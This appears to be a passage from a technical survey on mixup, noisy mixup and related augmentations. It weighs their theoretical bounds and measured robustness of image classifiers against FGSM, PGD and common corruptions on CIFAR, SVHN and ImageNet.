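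The one-input classifier used earlier to explain gradient masking shows how badly the approximation can fail. Suppose a class A point is at 0.3, a class B point is at 0.7, the boundary is at 0.5, and k = 1,000, which makes the boundary very steep. The model predicts the correct class with near certainty at both points, so the ordinary loss and all the extra terms are below 10⁻⁸⁰. The exact mixup loss is 8.3, because the model's predictions are also nearly certain at mixed points between the two, where the labels are soft. Exact mixup training would therefore penalise this classifier heavily, while the approximate version would barely penalise it. The approximate adversarial loss for a perturbation of 0.25 is also close to zero, but the true value is 50.

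### Why this gives no guarantee at 8/255

For a deep network under PGD at the usual CIFAR-10 budget, the bound fails for two separate reasons.

One limitation is that the radius the theorem covers may be too small. An L∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have an L2 length of 1.74. For the theorem to cover it at α = 1, the estimated margin |f|/‖∇f‖ would have to be at least 5.2 for every training image. The conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network that Paiton and colleagues tested had already fallen below 2% accuracy at an L2 length of 0.25, about a twentieth of that margin. Mixup might increase the margin, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to increase that much. The conversion between norms is conservative, because a perturbation with every pixel at its limit seldom points in the worst L2 direction. A network could therefore be robust at 8/255 without meeting this requirement, but the theorem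 would not prove that it was.

The other reason is that the approximate adversarial loss uses the network's gradient only at the original image. FGSM uses the same information, but PGD's repeated steps can cross the creases of a ReLU network, where its slope changes, and reach a steep region that the original gradient doesn't reveal. The formula omits these changes in slope because the network's curvature is zero away from the creases, which makes R₃ zero.

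Zhang and colleagues claim only that mixup by itself can help against small attacks, which tend to be single-step ones. They leave iterative attacks and the combination with adversarial training to future work. In their experiment, a network trained with mixup kept more of its accuracy under FGSM on 1,000 SVHN test images than one with standard training. They drew λ from an asymmetric distribution, Beta(5, 0.5), for which q is only about 0.14. The result is consistent with the theorem but doesn't show that the theorem explains it, because soft labels alone might produce a similar gain under a single-step attack.

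### GenLabel's tighter bound

Sohn and colleagues extend the argument to GenLabel, their method of relabelling blends by estimated class densities. They prove that

approximate mixup loss > approximate GenLabel loss ≥ approximate adversarial loss

for a radius that again depends on the smallest cosine and the length of the images. GenLabel's loss is thus the tighter upper bound of the two at that radius.

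The four points above show why relabelling has this effect. As the classes become more compact, GenLabel's S-shaped labels approach a sharp switch, so each blend gets the full label of the nearer class. With these labels, the exact loss in the example falls from 0.320 to 0.236, just above the exact adversarial loss of 0.234. Mixup's proportional labels add loss on blends that the classifier already puts on the correct side.

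The proof needs more conditions than the original. Each class must follow a Gaussian distribution, with the two centres on opposite sides of zero, and the spread of one class can be at most about 3.7 times that of the other. The mixing weight must be uniform, and the result holds only in the limit where both classes shrink towards their centres. The model must still classify every training point correctly.

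Sohn and colleagues conclude from the tighter bound that GenLabel improves on mixup's robustness. The bound alone doesn't establish this, because it compares the two losses for the same model, while training on different losses produces different models. Their tests on small tabular datasets support the conclusion. Accuracy under FGSM was 5 to 15 percentage points higher with GenLabel than with mixup, though on 16 datasets chosen because GenLabel did best on them. The gain was marginal on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. This is roughly what one would expect, since real photographs are far from two compact Gaussian clusters.

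### Average loss and worst-case loss

A more basic objection to treating mixup as a defence is that it minimises the average loss over blends whose distribution is fixed before training starts, whereas adversarial training searches for the worst case again whenever the model changes. If the loss is 0.01 on 999 of 1,000 samples and 5 on the other, the average is only 0.015, but an attacker who can reach that one sample causes a loss of 5.

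Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, express this difference in a common notation. They describe a training method by three choices:

- a reference distribution, from which the training samples come;
- an ambiguity set, which contains all the distributions the model should be prepared for;
- a rule for turning the losses on those distributions into one objective, such as taking the worst.

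Mixup changes the reference distribution from the original examples to the blends, but its ambiguity set contains only that one distribution, so there is no worst case to look for. Distributionally robust optimisation keeps the original examples as its reference, uses a ball of nearby distributions as its ambiguity set, and minimises the loss on the worst of them. Adversarial training takes this form if the set contains every distribution that can be produced by moving each image by at most ε. In their experiments, Hanselle and colleagues approximate the worst case with projected gradient steps, as PGD does.

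They work out the consequence for linear regression with squared loss and an intercept, where mixup has an exact formula. At α = 1 it is

mixup loss = (2/3) · ordinary loss + (1/3) · (average label − average prediction)²

At the best ordinary solution, the average prediction equals the average label, so the last term is zero. The remaining factor of 2/3 doesn't affect which weights are best, so mixup and ordinary training have the same solution and the same sensitivity to perturbations. By contrast, distributionally robust optimisation, and even adding random Gaussian noise, penalises the size of the weights, which directly limits how far a small perturbation can move the output.

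This equivalence is specific to linear models with squared loss. Hanselle and colleagues construct a two-class dataset on which mixup does change the solution of logistic regression, as the terms R₁ and R₂ would suggest. Mixup can thus make a classifier smoother, but any improvement in its worst-case performance is a by-product, because the training does not include a search for worst-case perturbations.

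In their experiments on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and similar damage, the error was 25.1% with standard training, 23.0% with mixup and 19.5% with the worst-case method. None of this damage was designed to fool the model, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about attacks. It does show that mixup and a search for the worst case have different effects in practice. The two are compatible, because mixup changes the reference distribution while the worst-case method changes the ambiguity set.

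### Directions that blends never cover

An average over blends also omits some directions entirely, so Verma and colleagues did not expect Manifold Mixup to withstand attacks that can use any direction.

R₁ and R₂ both depend on the gradient only through its product with differences between training images. Mixup therefore doesn't penalise any component of the gradient that is at right angles to all those differences.

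Suppose, for example, that each of the four points also has a third coordinate, equal to 0. Every blend then has a third coordinate of 0 too, so the third weight doesn't affect the mixup loss, and training leaves it at its starting value. If that value is 3, the weights are (1, 0, 3). The exact mixup loss is still 0.320, but every margin shrinks from 2 to 0.63. An attacker with a budget of 2/3 can now change the prediction at all four points, mostly by altering the third coordinate, and the exact adversarial loss rises from 0.234 to 0.749, more than twice the mixup loss. The theorem still holds, but only because its protected radius has shrunk to 0.21.

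Photographs vary at least slightly in most directions, so the penalty is seldom zero, but it is weak in directions where training images differ little. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so images vary little in fine patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel. An L∞ attacker can create such patterns freely. This is one reason to add random noise to the blends, since noise moves them off the lines between images in every direction.

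Verma and colleagues nevertheless thought some protection was possible. If the blends overlap with the adversarial examples an attacker would normally find, the attacker has to search a wider set of directions, which takes more computation. When they tested this idea, Manifold Mixup improved accuracy under FGSM attacks, but they found no significant improvement under PGD.

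## Adding noise to mixed samples, and the thickness of the boundary

Adding noise to mixed samples can cover some of the directions that plain blends miss. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, add noise to mixup for a different reason, which is to make the classifier's boundary thicker. They call a boundary thick if the classifier's confidence changes gradually as an input crosses it, and thin if the change is abrupt. They argue that thick boundaries are harder to attack.

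### Measuring thickness

Suppose the classifier puts the input x_r in class i and the input x_s in class j. For any input x, let g(x) be its confidence in class i minus its confidence in class j. This difference lies between −1 and 1 and is zero on the boundary between the two classes. The points on the line segment joining the two inputs are x(t) = t·x_r + (1 − t)·x_s, with t between 0 and 1. Boundary thickness is then

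Θ = average over pairs of [ ‖x_r − x_s‖ · ∫₀¹ 1{α < g(x(t)) < β} dt ]

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere, so the integral gives the share of the segment on which g lies between α and β. Multiplying this share by the segment's length gives a distance between two level sets, the inputs where g equals α and those where it equals β. For example, if g falls evenly from 1 to −1 along a segment of length 4, it lies between 0 and 0.75 on 37.5% of the segment, and the thickness is 1.5.

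The result depends on the pairs chosen. Yang and colleagues take a random training image as x_r and an adversarial example made from it as x_s, using 20-step PGD aimed at a random wrong class. They set α = 0 and β = 0.75, evaluate the network at 128 points along each segment and average over 320 images. Their L2 budget is 1.0 on standardised pixel values, or about 0.2 on the usual 0-to-1 scale.

Using pairs of random training images would take less computation because it requires no attack. But the line between two such images usually crosses the boundary at a slant, which inflates the measured thickness. A line at 60 degrees to the perpendicular is twice as long between the same two level sets as a perpendicular line.

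### The linear case

For a linear classifier with two classes, g depends only on the score u = w·x + b:

g(u) = 2σ(u) − 1, where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

If the segment is perpendicular to the boundary and long enough to reach both level sets, Yang and colleagues' formula is

thickness = (g⁻¹(β) − g⁻¹(α)) / ‖w‖

Here g⁻¹(v) = ln((1 + v)/(1 − v)) is the score at which the difference in confidence equals v. For α = 0 and β = 0.75, the numerator is ln 7, or about 1.95, so the thickness is 0.97 if ‖w‖ = 2 and 0.49 if ‖w‖ = 4.

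These two classifiers can have the same boundary. In the earlier example with training points at (±2, ±1), the weights (2, 0) and (4, 0) both put the boundary on the vertical axis, 2 units from every point. Doubling w and b together halves the thickness without moving the boundary. An attacker still has to cover the same distance, so thickness alone doesn't determine robustness.

Thickness does give some information about an input's distance from the boundary. With α = 0, the measured part of a perpendicular segment lies between the input and the boundary, so for a linear classifier it can't be longer than the input's margin. A thick boundary therefore implies a large margin, but the margin can be any size when the boundary is thin.

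Networks have the same problem of scale. Dividing a trained network's logits by a constant greater than 1 generally thickens its boundary without changing any of its predictions. Mixup's soft labels also reduce confidence between the classes, so mixup should thicken the boundary even if it doesn't move it.

### When thickness equals the margin

A support vector machine is a linear classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. Its weights are conventionally scaled so that those points score −1 and 1. If α and β are the values of g at these two scores, about −0.46 and 0.46, the thickness is 2/‖w‖. For the four points above, the weights are (0.5, 0) and the thickness is 4, the full width of the empty band between the classes. Textbooks call this width the margin, and it is twice the distance from the boundary to the nearest points. The scale of the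 weights is not a problem here because the training points fix α and β.

Yang and colleagues also recover the margin for nonlinear classifiers. They set α = 0 and β = 1, take x_s to be the boundary point nearest to x_r, and replace the average over pairs with the minimum. The whole segment between x_r and x_s then counts towards the thickness, and the result is the smallest margin in the dataset.

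### Mixup as a solution to a thickness problem

In their main theorem, Yang and colleagues show that a classifier which fits mixup's labels perfectly is optimal in one sense of thickness. For two classes, they consider every window of values (α, β) with a fixed width 1/c, where c is a whole number above 1. They measure thickness along the lines between training examples of different classes, and ask which classifier has the greatest thickness in its worst window:

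maximise over classifiers f [ min over windows with β − α = 1/c of Θ(f, α, β) ]

For c = 2, the proof divides the range from −1 to 1 into four windows of width 0.5. The shares of a segment that fall in these windows can't add up to more than 1, so at least one share is a quarter or less. If a classifier matches mixup's labels, its g changes at a constant rate along the segment and every window gets exactly a quarter, which is the largest the smallest share can be. On a segment of length 4, its worst-case thickness is 1, whereas a classifier that jumps straight from one class to the other has a thickness of zero.

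Yang and colleagues point out that mixup's solution is only one of several. Suppose g zigzags along the segment at a constant speed, going from −1 to 1, back to −1 and then to 1 again. Each window still covers a quarter of the segment in total, so the thickness is the same. But the zigzag first crosses the boundary after a sixth of the segment instead of half, so an attacker moving along this line has only a third as far to go. Yang and colleagues prefer the straight solution for this reason, and mixup favours it because the zigzag doesn't fit the mixed labels.

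The theorem also assumes that the classifier can match every blend's label exactly, which may be impossible because the labels of different blends can conflict. Yang and colleagues say it is unclear whether a nearly perfect fit would bring the boundary close to the optimal thickness. The theorem concerns thickness along lines between training examples, but they measured it along the directions of attacks, where the boundary could still be thin.

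### Does a thicker boundary mean a more robust network?

Yang and colleagues use an artificial dataset to show how a network can end up with a thin boundary. They arranged two classes of points in squares like those of a chessboard, with a gap of 0.6 between neighbouring squares, and padded each point with noise to give it 100 dimensions. A network trained on these points learned the chessboard pattern. When they also shifted each square up or down along a third axis by only 0.05, the network used that axis instead and fitted a thin boundary into the narrow gap between the shifted squares. This boundary is simpler than a chessboard, but an attacker can cross it with a much smaller change to the input.

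On CIFAR-10, they measured boundary thickness in several kinds of network. Mixup gave the thickest boundaries, followed by standard training with weight decay and then without it. Accuracy on images with common corruptions, such as blur, noise and simulated weather, followed the same order. They also adversarially trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, under many settings. Models with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy and a smaller robust generalisation gap, the difference between robust accuracy on training images and on test images. An approximate measure of the average margin did not separate the more robust models from the less robust ones.

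A larger test didn't confirm thickness as a general measure. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 models with different architectures, training methods and other settings, and attacked them with ten-step PGD at 8/255. The rank correlation between thickness and the robust generalisation gap was −0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation was strong only among models with plain adversarial training, the kind Yang and colleagues had studied. Perhaps the other training methods change a model's confidence as well as its boundary, and thickness responds to both. Comparing thickness across training methods, such as mixup and adversarial training, is therefore unreliable.

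### Noisy mixup

Yang and colleagues' own training method, noisy mixup, blends ordinary images with images of pure noise. It changes the mixup procedure in three ways:

1. Before blending a pair, the trainer replaces one of its images with a noise image with probability 0.5.
2. Every pixel value in the noise image is an independent random number between 0 and 1.
3. The noise image belongs to an extra class called "NONE", which is the eleventh class on CIFAR-10.

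The trainer then averages the two inputs and the two labels as usual. If a cat image has a pixel of 0.2, the noise image has 0.9 there, and λ is 0.7, the mixed pixel is 0.41 and the label is 0.7 cat, 0.3 NONE. Adding ordinary noise would keep the label as cat, whereas noisy mixup trains the network to become steadily less certain as the share of noise increases. These blends also cover fine-grained directions that blends of two photographs mostly miss, but they sample those directions only at random.

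The table gives the percentage of test images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly under attack in Yang and colleagues' experiments. The PGD attacks take 20 steps under an L∞ budget. In the last column, the attacker computes the adversarial examples on a ResNet-110 and transfers them to the ResNet-18.

| Dataset and training | Clean | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 6/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Transfer, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
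| CIFAR-10, mixup | 96.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 46.3 |
| CIFAR-10, noisy mixup | 94.4 | 25.7 | 16.2 | 11.7 | 78.0 |
| CIFAR-100, mixup | 78.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| CIFAR-100, noisy mixup | 72.2 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 60.1 |

The noise clearly helps, but the CIFAR-10 model still misclassifies 88% of test images under PGD at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model, which has a different architecture, kept 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD at this budget. The noisy mixup model's accuracy under PGD varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and a stronger attack might lower it further. Its 78.0% accuracy under the transfer attack measures only how well it resists adversarial examples made for another network. PGD finds successful perturbations within the same budget for most of the images that the model classifies correctly under the transfer attack.

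Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 6.1 points on CIFAR-100. The drop on CIFAR-100 was smaller with the larger ResNet-50, at 3.8 points, and that model's accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 4.3% with noisy mixup and 1.0% with mixup.

Yang and colleagues tested robustness to common corruptions on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, versions of the test sets with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Noisy mixup raised accuracy from 78.5% to 83.6% on CIFAR-10-C, but only from 51.3% to 52.5% on CIFAR-100-C.

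### The noise class and the blending

These gains might come from learning to recognise noise as a separate class, or they might depend on blending noise with real images. To distinguish between these explanations, Yang and colleagues also trained a network on CIFAR-10 with the "NONE" class, but mixed real images only with real images and noise only with noise.

| Training | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Common corruptions |
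|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 6.3 | 2.0 | 78.5 |
| Mixup with a separate noise class | 11.3 | 4.4 | 82.1 |
| Noisy mixup | 25.7 | 11.7 | 83.6 |

The separate noise class accounts for about a quarter of the improvement under PGD, at both budgets, and about 70% of the improvement on corruptions. Blending noise with real images accounts for the rest. These shares are rough because the PGD results vary a good deal between runs. All three versions also mix real images with one another, so the experiment doesn't show whether that mixing is necessary. A network trained only on blends of single images with noise might do as well against PGD.

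### Noisy feature mixup

*Noisy Feature Mixup* (Lim, Erichson and colleagues, 2021) adds noise to mixed examples inside the network as well as at the input. Like Manifold Mixup, it averages two examples at a randomly chosen layer, which may be the input. It then multiplies each averaged value by 1 + σ_mult·ξ and adds σ_add·ξ′, where ξ and ξ′ are fresh random numbers with an average of zero.

The usual settings are σ_add = 0.4 and σ_mult = 0.2. With ξ = 1 and ξ′ = −0.5, an averaged value of 2.0 becomes 1.2 × 2.0 − 0.2 = 2.2. The multiplicative noise scales with the value it acts on, so only the additive noise affects units at zero. Unlike noisy mixup, this method has no noise class, and the noise doesn't alter the label. The network runs without noise at test time, so an attacker doesn't face random gradients.

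Lim and colleagues extend the Taylor expansion of the mixup loss to include the noise. In the simplest case, with two classes and independent additive Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ at the input, the noise adds the term

(σ²/2) · average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

where f is the score and pᵢ is the confidence in class 1. Mixup's own terms penalise the gradient only along differences between training images. The noise term penalises it in every direction equally.

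In the earlier example with weights (1, 0, 3), mixup never changes the harmful third weight. Noise with σ = 0.4 adds a penalty of about 0.084 at these weights and only 0.008 if the third weight is zero. Training with noise therefore pushes that weight towards zero and restores the larger margins.

Lim and colleagues also prove a bound like the one for mixup. For small amounts of mixing and noise, their loss is approximately an upper limit on an adversarial loss plus an extra penalty. The noise levels appear in the penalty but not in the formula for the protected radius, so for a given network, adding noise doesn't increase the size of attack that the bound covers. Any gain must come from noise changing the network that training produces.

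Under seven-step PGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks trained with noisy feature mixup kept more accuracy than those trained with mixup or Manifold Mixup, which improved little on standard training. Adversarial training still did better. In one comparison, a model adversarially trained at a stated L2 budget of 0.01, a fiftieth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, was more robust than the noisy feature mixup models but 1 to 1.5 points less accurate on clean images. Lim and colleagues suggest adversarial training where adversarial examples are the main concern, and present their method as a less compute-intensive way to get a better balance between robustness and clean accuracy at low noise levels.

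### Noise and mixing under common corruptions

The paper's most detailed ablation, which switches parts of the method on and off, uses random noise instead of attacks. One test adds white noise to every pixel, and the other adds salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels fully dark or fully bright. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-100 at the strongest level of each.

| Training | Clean | White noise | Salt and pepper |
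|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.9 | 23.5 | 15.1 |
| Noise only | 78.1 | 46.6 | 28.4 |
| Manifold Mixup only | 79.7 | 23.8 | 14.8 |
| Both | 80.9 | 55.3 | 34.4 |

Mixing improves clean accuracy but by itself gives almost no resistance to either kind of damage. Noise provides most of the resistance, and combining it with mixing works better than noise alone. Doubling both noise levels raised accuracy under white noise to 66.4%, with clean accuracy at 80.3%. Training on noise would be expected to help with noisy test images, so this experiment favours the noise component.

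Mixing accounted for more of the improvement in a broader test. *NoisyMix* (Erichson, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar ablation on CIFAR-100-C, where only a few of the 15 corruptions are forms of noise. Accuracy was 47.4% with neither component, 49.5% with noise only, 53.2% with mixing only and 58.7% with both. The combined gain of 11.3 points is larger than the sum of the two separate gains, 7.9 points.

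These proportions may not carry over to adversarial attacks, because improving resistance to either corruption or attack can reduce resistance to the other. On ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of ImageNet, Erichson and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 32.1% accuracy, compared with 39.2% for one with standard training. Their full method, which adds other image transformations and a penalty for inconsistent predictions, reached 52.3%.

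## What training on mixed samples alone withstands

Networks trained on mixed samples, with no added noise or adversarial examples, are much more accurate under FGSM than ordinary networks, but they lose almost all of this advantage under PGD at the usual budgets. Early papers on mixing reported mainly FGSM scores, which made mixing look like a stronger defence than it is.

### Early results under FGSM

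Verma and colleagues tested mixup and Manifold Mixup with a white-box attack, in which the attacker had full access to each network. The table gives percentage accuracy under FGSM.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 36.32 | – | 21.49 |
| Mixup | 71.51 | 40.7 | 56.98 |
| Manifold Mixup | 77.50 | 44.96 | 65.91 |
| Adversarial training (seven-step PGD) | 56.10 | – | 72.80 |

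Both mixing methods scored higher than adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but FGSM scores from different papers are hard to compare. The 56.10% for adversarial training comes from Mądry and colleagues' model, which has a different architecture, and Verma and colleagues state no perturbation budget for their own attack. Their network without mixing also did surprisingly well, whereas another ordinary CIFAR-10 network had only 4.60% accuracy under FGSM in a 2025 comparison.

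Yun and colleagues ran a similar test on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Its accuracy under FGSM was 8.2% without mixing, 24.4% with mixup and 31.0% with CutMix. Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image and keeps the original label, reached only 11.5%, so most of CutMix's gain must come from the pasted patch, the divided label or both.

CutMix can cut a patch that shows only background, such as the grass in a dog photograph. To avoid this, *SaliencyMix* computes a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image most likely to attract a viewer's eye, and cuts the patch from around the map's highest point. Uddin, Monira and colleagues (2020) report 32.96% accuracy under FGSM on ImageNet, about two points above CutMix, but they tested no stronger attack.

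### PGD at the usual budget

In *Mixup Inference*, Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019) proposed a defence that mixes images at prediction time, but they also attacked a network trained with mixup alone. They trained a ResNet-50 with mixup (α = 1) and ran PGD on 1,000 test images, with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. The table gives percentage accuracy.

| Dataset | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps | PGD, 200 steps | Targeted PGD |
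|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.1 | at most 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.2 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.2 | at most 1 |

Ordinary PGD raises the loss on the correct label, while targeted PGD lowers the loss on one chosen wrong label. Targeted PGD reduced accuracy more here. On CIFAR-10, going from 10 to 200 steps lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point, while switching to the targeted objective lowered it by at least two more. So most of the images that survived ordinary PGD had adversarial examples within the budget that the attack failed to find.

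Pang and colleagues' paper came out before AutoAttack, but AutoAttack could hardly change the conclusion because accuracy was already at most 1%. Yang and colleagues' mixup networks, the baseline for noisy mixup, did equally badly under PGD at this budget.

Verma and colleagues also found no significant gain under PGD. To check whether gradient masking explained their FGSM scores, they ran PGD for 200 steps of size 0.01 with no limit on the total perturbation. Accuracy fell to 1% with mixup and 0% with Manifold Mixup, which they took as evidence that masking was not the main cause of those scores.

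The check rules out gradients that are useless everywhere. But 200 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel value by 2, twice its range on the usual 0-to-1 scale. An attack that can move that far can get out of a region of poor gradients around the original image and still succeed. The check is therefore weak evidence of how well a single step works from the original image, which determines an FGSM score.

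### Mixing without flips and crops

Researchers seldom use mixing on its own. They usually combine it with classical transformations, such as random crops, horizontal flips, small rotations and changes of colour. Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, separated the two. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with five kinds of augmentation:

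- mixup, with α = 1;
- Manifold Mixup, with α = 2;
- CutMix, with α = 1;
- Cutout, with a 16 × 16 hole;
- replacement of a training image by one of the same class from a diffusion model, a type of image generator (on CIFAR-10 only).

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues used each method alone and together with classical transformations. They varied the probability of augmenting an image from 0.1 to 1 in ten steps, and averaged three training runs for each setting. The attack was 100-step PGD, with a main budget of 0.1 under L2 or 1/255 under L∞. These are a fifth and an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, and were chosen because they were just large enough to show differences between the networks.

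They plot the scores and summarise the trends as follows, relative to a network without any augmentation.

| Augmentation | Robustness, used alone | Robustness, with classical transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Classical transformations only | – | large increase |
| Mixup | large decrease | small increase |
| Manifold Mixup | large decrease | small increase |
| CutMix | large decrease | small increase |
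| Cutout | small decrease | large increase |
| Generated images | little change | small increase |

All three mixing methods made the network less robust when used alone. Combined with classical transformations, they beat the unaugmented baseline, but the transformations alone did better, so mixing seems to have cancelled part of the transformations' benefit. Robustness also fell as the share of mixed images in the training data grew. Earlier papers had generally tested only one fixed share.

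Manifold Mixup and CutMix alone raised clean accuracy considerably but lowered robustness, and mixup alone lowered both. Classical transformations raised both, and their effect on clean accuracy was large in Uddin and colleagues' results. Crops and flips reduced a ResNet-18's CIFAR-10 error from 10.63% to 4.72%, whereas CutMix alone reduced it to 9.44%. Using all three reduced it to 3.78%.

These findings seem to contradict the early FGSM results, and Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues suggest that classical transformations may account for the earlier gains. That can't explain the ImageNet result, because Yun and colleagues used resizing, cropping and flipping for their baseline too. The difference between FGSM and 100-step PGD is a more likely explanation.

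At a perturbation budget of 1/255, the CIFAR-10 networks misclassified between roughly 60% and 95% of test images. At 8/255, every network in the study misclassified more than 99%, including those trained with classical transformations. The choice of augmentation affects robustness to very small perturbations, but none of these methods is a defence at the usual budget. All the experiments used images, and Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues caution that the results may differ in other domains.

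### Roughness of the decision function

To explain why mixing reduced robustness, Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues measured how often a random change to an image alters the network's prediction. They call this decision-function roughness:

roughness = average over test images x of the share of random points z, at distance ε from x, where the predicted class of z differs from that of x

They sample only points at exactly the distance ε because, in high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. With 3,072 pixel values, the part of the ball within 0.99ε of its centre holds only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the volume.

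Roughness correlated strongly with vulnerability to PGD. It was high with mixup or CutMix alone, medium with Manifold Mixup, and low with classical transformations. This is unexpected because mixup's approximate loss penalises steep changes in the score, and because Verma and colleagues had found that Manifold Mixup smoothed the boundary on a two-dimensional dataset of interlocking spirals. In two dimensions, however, blends can cover most of the space between the classes, which they can't do for images.

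The correlation doesn't prove that roughness causes vulnerability, since both might depend on how well a network has learned its classes. The measure also gives little information about the worst direction. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, random changes altered roughly 0.3% to 1% of predictions, while PGD with an L2 budget of 0.1 raised the error to about 50% to 90%.

### Mixed images and non-robust features

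A second proposed explanation involves non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to a person. An attacker can exploit them because small perturbations can change them. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues tested whether augmented images resemble such patterns. They used two existing sets of CIFAR-10 images, one built with an adversarially trained network to contain robust features and the other with an ordinary network to contain non-robust features.

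They took 10,000 images from each of these sets and 10,000 augmented images, and described every image by 100 numbers computed from a pretrained network's activations. They then found each augmented image's nearest neighbour. The table shows the percentage of augmented images whose nearest neighbour was in each set.

| Augmentation | Another augmented image | Robust set | Non-robust set |
|---|---|---|---|
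| Classical transformations | 77.83 | 8.81 | 13.36 |
| Cutout | 61.84 | 9.95 | 28.21 |
| Generated images | 43.43 | 17.73 | 38.84 |
| Mixup | 27.47 | 19.71 | 52.82 |
| CutMix | 16.22 | 30.13 | 53.65 |
| Mixup with classical transformations | 85.88 | 4.83 | 9.29 |

Over half of the mixup and CutMix images were closest to a non-robust image. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues suggest that training on such images could make a network more vulnerable.

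Mixed images may just be more spread out, a simpler explanation that also fits the table. Fewer of them have another mixed image as their nearest neighbour, so they are more often close to the robust set too. Among images whose neighbour came from one of the two feature sets, the non-robust share was 73% for mixup, 64% for CutMix and 74% for Cutout. By this measure CutMix looks safer than Cutout, though it reduced robustness more. The comparison also covers only the training images, so it doesn't show which features the networks learned.

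### How much of the FGSM gain comes from soft labels

In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared augmentation methods on WRN-34-10, a wide 34-layer network. The table gives percentage accuracy for three of the training methods.

| Dataset and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no augmentation | 91.13 | 4.60 | 0.43 | 1.77 |
| CIFAR-10, mixup | 90.85 | 21.43 | 6.22 | 11.38 |
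| CIFAR-10, CutMix | 90.55 | 23.43 | 4.89 | 12.19 |
| CIFAR-100, no augmentation | 69.84 | 2.81 | 5.98 | 4.01 |
| CIFAR-100, mixup | 67.17 | 7.53 | 15.15 | 6.62 |
| CIFAR-100, CutMix | 68.10 | 8.41 | 13.92 | 7.47 |
| SVHN, no augmentation | 95.99 | 38.78 | 9.78 | 32.96 |
| SVHN, mixup | 95.41 | 53.64 | 1.36 | 23.07 |
| SVHN, CutMix | 95.85 | 62.26 | 5.35 | 59.37 |

On CIFAR-10, mixing raised accuracy by 17 to 19 points under FGSM but by only 4 to 6 points under PGD. On SVHN, both mixing methods raised accuracy under FGSM and lowered it under PGD. A tester who ran only FGSM would have concluded that mixing made the SVHN networks more robust.

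Wang and colleagues also trained the CIFAR-10 networks with and without soft labels. They define soft labels by label smoothing, which takes a small share of the weight from the correct class and divides it equally among the others. RandAugment, in the last row below, applies randomly chosen transformations to single images and doesn't mix classes.

| Training | Without soft labels | With soft labels |
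|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 4.60 | 16.67 |
| Mixup | 3.91 | 21.14 |
| CutMix | 14.52 | 21.14 |
| RandAugment | 6.37 | 43.48 |

The paper calls these figures robust accuracy, but most of those without soft labels match the FGSM scores in its main comparison, so they show resistance only to a single-step attack.

Blending images without soft labels did not improve accuracy under FGSM. Soft labels alone raised it by 12.07 points, about three quarters of the 16.54-point gain from mixup with both blending and soft labels. RandAugment with soft labels scored twice as high as mixup, although it never creates a sample between two classes. Mixup's gain under FGSM is therefore weak evidence that samples between classes protect a network.

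Soft labels explain less of CutMix's gain, since CutMix had 14.52% accuracy without them. That comparison is less certain because the ablation lists the same clean accuracy and the same accuracy under attack for mixup and CutMix with soft labels. One entry may be a copying error, since the main comparison gives CutMix 23.43% under FGSM and the ablation gives it 21.14%.

Soft labels evidently don't raise FGSM scores in every case. PuzzleMix, which mixes the salient parts of two images and also mixes their labels, had only 4.92% accuracy under FGSM in the main comparison.

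### Why soft labels can mislead a single-step attack

With soft labels, the loss is lowest at a finite score. Consider again a classifier with two classes and one score f. If an image has the label 1, its loss keeps falling as f rises, so training keeps pushing the score up. If the label is 0.9, the loss is lowest at f = ln 9, or about 2.2, so training pulls the scores of all such images towards that value. If the score stays close to this value throughout a region, its gradient there is small.

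A small gradient doesn't stop FGSM, which uses only the gradient's sign. But when the score surface is nearly flat, minor bumps can determine that sign, and the gradient may then give little information about where the score falls steeply further away.

For example, suppose an attacker can raise or lower two pixel values by up to 0.3 each. Call the changes u and v, and let the score be

f = 2.2 − u − 30uv

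At the original image, the slope is −1 for u and 0 for v. FGSM therefore raises u to 0.3 and does not change v. The score falls only to 1.9, and the prediction stays the same. PGD with steps of 0.1 also raises u first, but once u is 0.1, the slope for v is −3, so PGD starts to raise v as well. After four steps, both changes are 0.3 and the score is −0.8, so the image is misclassified.

A classifier with the score 2.2 − 4u − 4v is also vulnerable within this budget, but FGSM lowers its score to −0.2 in one step. Testing only with FGSM would make the curved classifier look robust and the linear one look vulnerable, although PGD defeats both.

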